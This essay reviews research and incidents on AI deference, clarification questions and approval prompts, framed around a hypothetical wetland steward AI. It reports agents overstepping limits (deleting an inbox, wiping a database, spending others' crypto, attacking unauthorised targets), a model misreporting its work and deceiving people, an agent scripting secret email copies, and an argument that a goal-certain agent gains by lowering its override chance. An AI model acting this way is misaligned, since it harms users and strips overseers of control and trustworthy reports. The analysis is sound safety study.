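The proposed robot assumes that the person anticipates how an ordinary learner might misread her. If she wanted the tall shape, she would place her block on top, since this can't make the learner think she wants the wide one. So if she places it beside the stack, the robot concludes that she wants the wide shape, however unlikely it had thought that was. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal joint strategy in games they call action-separable, where each goal has its own distinctive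 best actions and the person loses nothing by using them as a signal. The method takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

Their proof is about perfectly rational players, and they leave for future work the case where one action is best for several goals. The method makes it easier for people to correct a robot that is confident in the wrong goal from its list, but it doesn't help if the right goal isn't on the list. In the limit of perfect rationality, the robot becomes completely certain after one move, so if the person placed the block by accident, no later move could change the robot's belief.

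Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people. He shows that, other things being equal, a higher chance that people will override such an agent lowers its expected success at any goal that takes time and doesn't depend on their welfare. Suppose its goal is worth 100, and there is a 5% chance of an override that would lose 80. The agent expects to lose 4, so it would give up as much as 2 to halve that chance. Clark regards this part of the argument as close to true by definition. It doesn't show that the agent would find a way to reduce the chance while giving up that little.

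He excludes agents that are uncertain about their goals, which may prefer to defer under the conditions of the off-switch game. He also points out that an agent sure of its goal can still value oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes in pursuing it. This gives the steward a reason to defer that doesn't depend on uncertainty about values. For example, residents who know that one bank of the river collapses every spring can correct a steward that already knows exactly what they want. But that reason weakens as the steward becomes more competent and disappears once the steward knows the river better than they do.

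## How present AI agents ask questions and check in

The results on deference concern ideal agents that calculate what a person's decision is worth. Present AI agents are language models that use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line to carry out tasks. They don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses about human values, but they face a small version of the steward's problem, because people's requests leave things out and some mistakes are permanent.

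An agent acting on provisional values has to ask what an unclear request means, and to pause before a step that could do serious damage, even when the request is clear. Researchers have mostly tested whether agents ask, usually in software work, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Evidence about whether they pause comes mainly from records of how people use agents and from accidents.

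### Requests that leave things out

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that language models struggled to tell programming tasks with missing details from complete ones. When the models did ask, they got vital information and performed up to 74% better than they did without interaction.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks are based on real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork, and clients had paid at least $4,000 for each. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. It can ask a simulated client any number of questions. The client is a language model that has the full requirements, and another model checks each of its replies. Once the agent decides it knows enough, it writes the software without further help. It succeeds only if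 the software passes every test.

The success rates ranged from 39% to 67%, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at the top. Li and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models under other conditions:

| What the agent could find out | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the client | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions before and during the coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions before the coding only | 49% | 39% |
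| The complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but it recovered only 62% of what Luna lost through the missing details and 52% of what Flash lost. The agents could ask as many questions as they wanted, but they stopped when the client had fully revealed between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

Stopping early did less harm than these figures suggest, because the agents could work out some of the requirements that their clients hadn't revealed. Astra's client fully revealed 249 hidden requirements, but Astra correctly explained 404 of the 512 that the researchers asked about. It must have found the others in the request and the files, or inferred them. Inference works well in software because programs follow conventions, but a steward with a new power over a river has no such conventions to go by.

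Agents also misunderstood some of the answers they got. Depending on the model, they wrongly explained 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully revealed.

The second row of the table is the most surprising, because both models did far worse when they were free to ask more questions later. An ideal agent would do at least as well with this freedom, since it could still ask everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their early assumptions with what they learned later. They tested only two models this way, so stronger ones may do better. But a steward would have to keep learning for years while acting on what it had already learned, and this experiment suggests that combining the two is difficult in itself.

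The simulated client also makes the problem easier than usual, because it has every requirement from the start and never changes them, whereas real clients often discover what they want when they see a first version. The experiment measures how well agents extract answers that already exist, but the residents around the wetland may not have an answer yet.

### Which questions are worth asking

More questions don't necessarily produce better work. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help an agent fix reported bugs. When they removed some of the information from real bug reports, one agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. A description of what went wrong, such as an error message, seemed to matter most, but the ranking of details was very uncertain.

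The user also has to be able to answer the question. People who report a bug can usually share the error message, but they seldom know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the requested information was missing from the shortened report but present in the full one.

They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask better questions. It first learned from 3,000 examples of incomplete reports with suitable questions. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for four properties, which a judge model checked in this order:

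1. The report doesn't already contain the answers.
2. The questions are specific to this bug and differ from each other.
3. The user could answer them.
4. They ask for the kinds of information that help most.

A set of questions that scored too low on one property got zero on the later ones. The order matters because a model could otherwise score well on the third property by asking for information the user had already given.

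On 250 incomplete reports, a separate agent then tried to fix each bug with the answers:

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three bugs, which is too small to mean much. Its main advantage is that it asked about 40% fewer questions. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, hardly better than when the agent asked nothing. They think useless exchanges distracted the agent.

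Even after this training, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions asked for information that was in the full report but missing from the short one. GPT-5's share was almost the same. These systems are therefore still poor at judging what the other person knows.

Rewarding a steward for asking answerable questions would teach it to avoid questions that people can't answer yet, and some of those may be the most important. If the mentor can't follow the biology of the engineered microbes, the steward should explain the plan better or drop it, but a steward trained like CLARITI might ask him something easier instead.

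### Weighing a question against an interruption

Many agents use a confidence threshold to decide whether to ask, and act if they are, say, 85% sure what the user means. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, point out that such thresholds need tuning for each task and ignore what is at stake. Their agent instead asks if the value of information outweighs the demand on the user's attention.

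Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to San Jose, and the agent is 90% sure she means the city in California and not the one in Costa Rica. The right flight is worth 100 to her, and the wrong one, which she can't return, is worth −200. Booking at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, and booking after asking is worth 100, so the agent should ask unless the interruption is worse for her than losing 30. If the agent is 90% sure which of two songs she wants to hear, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, asking gains only 0.1. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold would treat both cases the same way, guessing in both if the threshold is 85% and asking in both if it is 95%.

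Dong and colleagues tested their rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when interruptions were heavily penalized. The rule doesn't require designers to tune a threshold, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize an interruption.

Like the overconfident wetland steward, an agent that follows this rule can't tell from its own calculation that its probabilities are wrong. The models in *Ambig-SWE* often didn't notice that anything was missing, and when a model doesn't notice, the calculation always favours going ahead.

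*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats mid-task questions the same way, with interruption and delay as the drawbacks. It cites research on office work by Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), who found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes a simpler control, an interruption budget that limits how often an agent may ask. It also scores how much of the user's attention each question takes. A question costs more if it is demanding, or if the agent could have avoided it. The second surcharge is

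$$w(q) = 1 - \frac{v(q)}{10}$$

where $v(q)$ is a judge model's score for how useful the answer was likely to be at the moment the agent asked. A question that scores 9 adds 0.1 to the cost, and one that scores 2 adds 0.8.

The budget covers requests for both confirmation and information. An agent that used it up on small matters might have none left when it was about to delete something, unless its designers made that confirmation compulsory.

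### The rules that developers write

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It wants its model, Claude, to understand a situation well enough to work out for itself any rule Anthropic might have written. Fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. According to *Claude's new constitution*, which introduces the document, the company keeps fixed prohibitions for a few especially high-stakes behaviours.

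The constitution mostly leaves it to Claude to judge when to pause. On long tasks, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that people can see and reverse. It should take special care before potentially destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to the rule for the cooking robot, which made the dough but stopped before baking. Claude should also stay within the scope that people have authorised, and be wary of concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply to its situation.

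OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) separates the two kinds of failure more explicitly. A model may misread what the user wants, so it should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask where appropriate. It may also understand the task but carry it out badly, so it should limit side effects and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

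The Model Spec goes into more detail on authorised scope than the constitution does. Its agreed scope covers which intermediate goals and side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop for approval. Under the spec, an agent that is unsure about a side effect should pause if a mistake would be worse than the interruption. Users can check an agreed scope more easily than an agent's judgement, but they have to think of the relevant limits in advance.

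Both documents therefore call for something like a value-of-information calculation without numbers, and neither instructs the model to assume the worst. Both rely on the model's estimate of how bad a mistake would be. They describe the behavior the developers want, which training may not produce.

### How often agents stop and people step in

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its models. Many came from Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which by default asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

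Anthropic argues that experienced users stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. The figures fit that explanation, but experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which goes wrong more often. The study can't show how many harmful actions these users missed.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather information about a fault, and 13% to clarify a vague request. These reasons all concern how to do the task. At most the remaining 31% of stops could have been requests for permission, so the study provides much better evidence about asking questions than about pausing before doing damage.

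The software, by contrast, shows approval prompts whether or not the model has any doubts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives the approval rate as 93%. At that rate, a user who approved everything without reading would give the same answer as the average user most of the time, and nobody could easily tell the two apart. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions were probably harmless.

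In the off-switch game, the robot had no reason to ask a person who approves everything. Approval fatigue suggests that an agent that asks too often can turn a careful person into one who approves everything. The theorems about mentors account for how many questions the agent asks, but they assume that the mentor's ten-thousandth answer is as good as his first.

In auto mode, a program decides in place of the user which of Claude Code's actions to block. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is better than constant approval requests, but points out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, because whoever wrote them is looking for a way past the program.

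### Acting without permission

Some failures happen because an agent loses an instruction that limits what it may do. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software apparently dropped her instruction when it compressed the material to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

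Afterwards, the agent told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because the rule was probably no longer in its memory by then, and language models readily agree with accusations. She had relied on an instruction that existed only as text, and the software lost that text. Nothing suggests that the agent wanted to escape her control.

Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026. After its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

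Other agents go ahead because a destructive step looks like the solution. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an April 2026 incident in which a Claude agent ran into an obstacle, decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume, and wiped the database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The company also lost its backups. Experienced Claude Code users watch the agent and interrupt it when needed, but that strategy would not have helped here because no person could have stepped in within nine seconds.

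William Baude, the professor in the article's title, was luckier. He asked Claude to update page numbers while he had lunch, and it accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The agent couldn't have asked first about a deletion it didn't intend, but Baude recovered the files from an online copy.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data-security company Cyera, examined 7,246 public reports of incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. It found 344 that involved companies, including 188 in which agents caused harm without any attacker. There was real damage in 137 cases, and the agent deleted data in 65 of those. The agents almost always had direct access to a command line or a code store and did not ask for confirmation. Cyera estimates that requiring human confirmation before irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344.

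Cyera sells security products, and dramatic cases are more likely to be reported publicly. Its estimate also assumes that the person would have read the request and refused, which is doubtful given approval fatigue. The estimate is more plausible if the confirmation appears only before irreversible actions, because people are more likely to take a rare prompt seriously.

An agent can also recognise that it may not have permission and decide for itself whether to go ahead. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model needed some currency on a test network for software developers, where the money has no real value. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model searched accounts whose recovery phrases were publicly known and found one with enough in it. It considered whether using the money was ethical, concluded that the funds were worthless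 and effectively abandoned, and spent them. Its final report didn't mention where they came from. OpenAI discovered this only in September, and concluded that the model had substituted its own judgement about likely harm for the owner's permission.

The model's estimate of the harm may well have been right. A value-of-information rule would then have favoured going ahead, because the expected loss was close to zero and asking would have taken time. But this calculation leaves out that people may want to decide what happens to their property even when nothing is at stake. A steward makes the same omission if its hypotheses about what people value include solar panels, hay and birds but not self-government.

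### Scope and capability

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Jain said it also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

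Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", in which a model stops before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying within scope with pushing through obstacles. That difficulty is a plausible source of the trouble, because an agent that learns to push through every obstacle may treat a missing permission the same way. However, the press accounts give no failure rates, and OpenAI has not yet established the cause.

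The UK government's AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's models through simulated cybersecurity work and recorded how often they attacked software makers that were not authorised targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though it went through a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the ground that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

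The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected that the targets weren't real. The work also required hacking, which most tasks don't. Still, three successive models overstepped more often as they became more capable. One would expect the opposite if understanding people's wishes better led a model to respect them. SmarterArticles reports a broader figure from researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, whose agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. Rates like these depend heavily on which tasks testers choose, so they don't predict how often an agent will overstep in ordinary use.

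The failures in these tests are more informative about a superintelligent steward than the successes. They show that a system can understand a limit, reason about it correctly and still cross it, which is what Soares feared in his example of the cancer cure. Good behaviour is weaker evidence because an agent that can't finish a job without its user's answers has a reason to ask for them whatever its values are. A steward that could predict those answers would not have that reason.

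Most remedies that work today are outside the model. A storage company can require a second person's key before anyone deletes a backup, and an employer can give an agent an account that can read email but not delete it. Both depend on people controlling the agent's access. Stuart Russell asked in November 2026 how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. A steward that ran the region's computers would administer many of these controls itself. A required confirmation would protect the wetland only if the person with the key understood the request and the steward had no other way to get the key.
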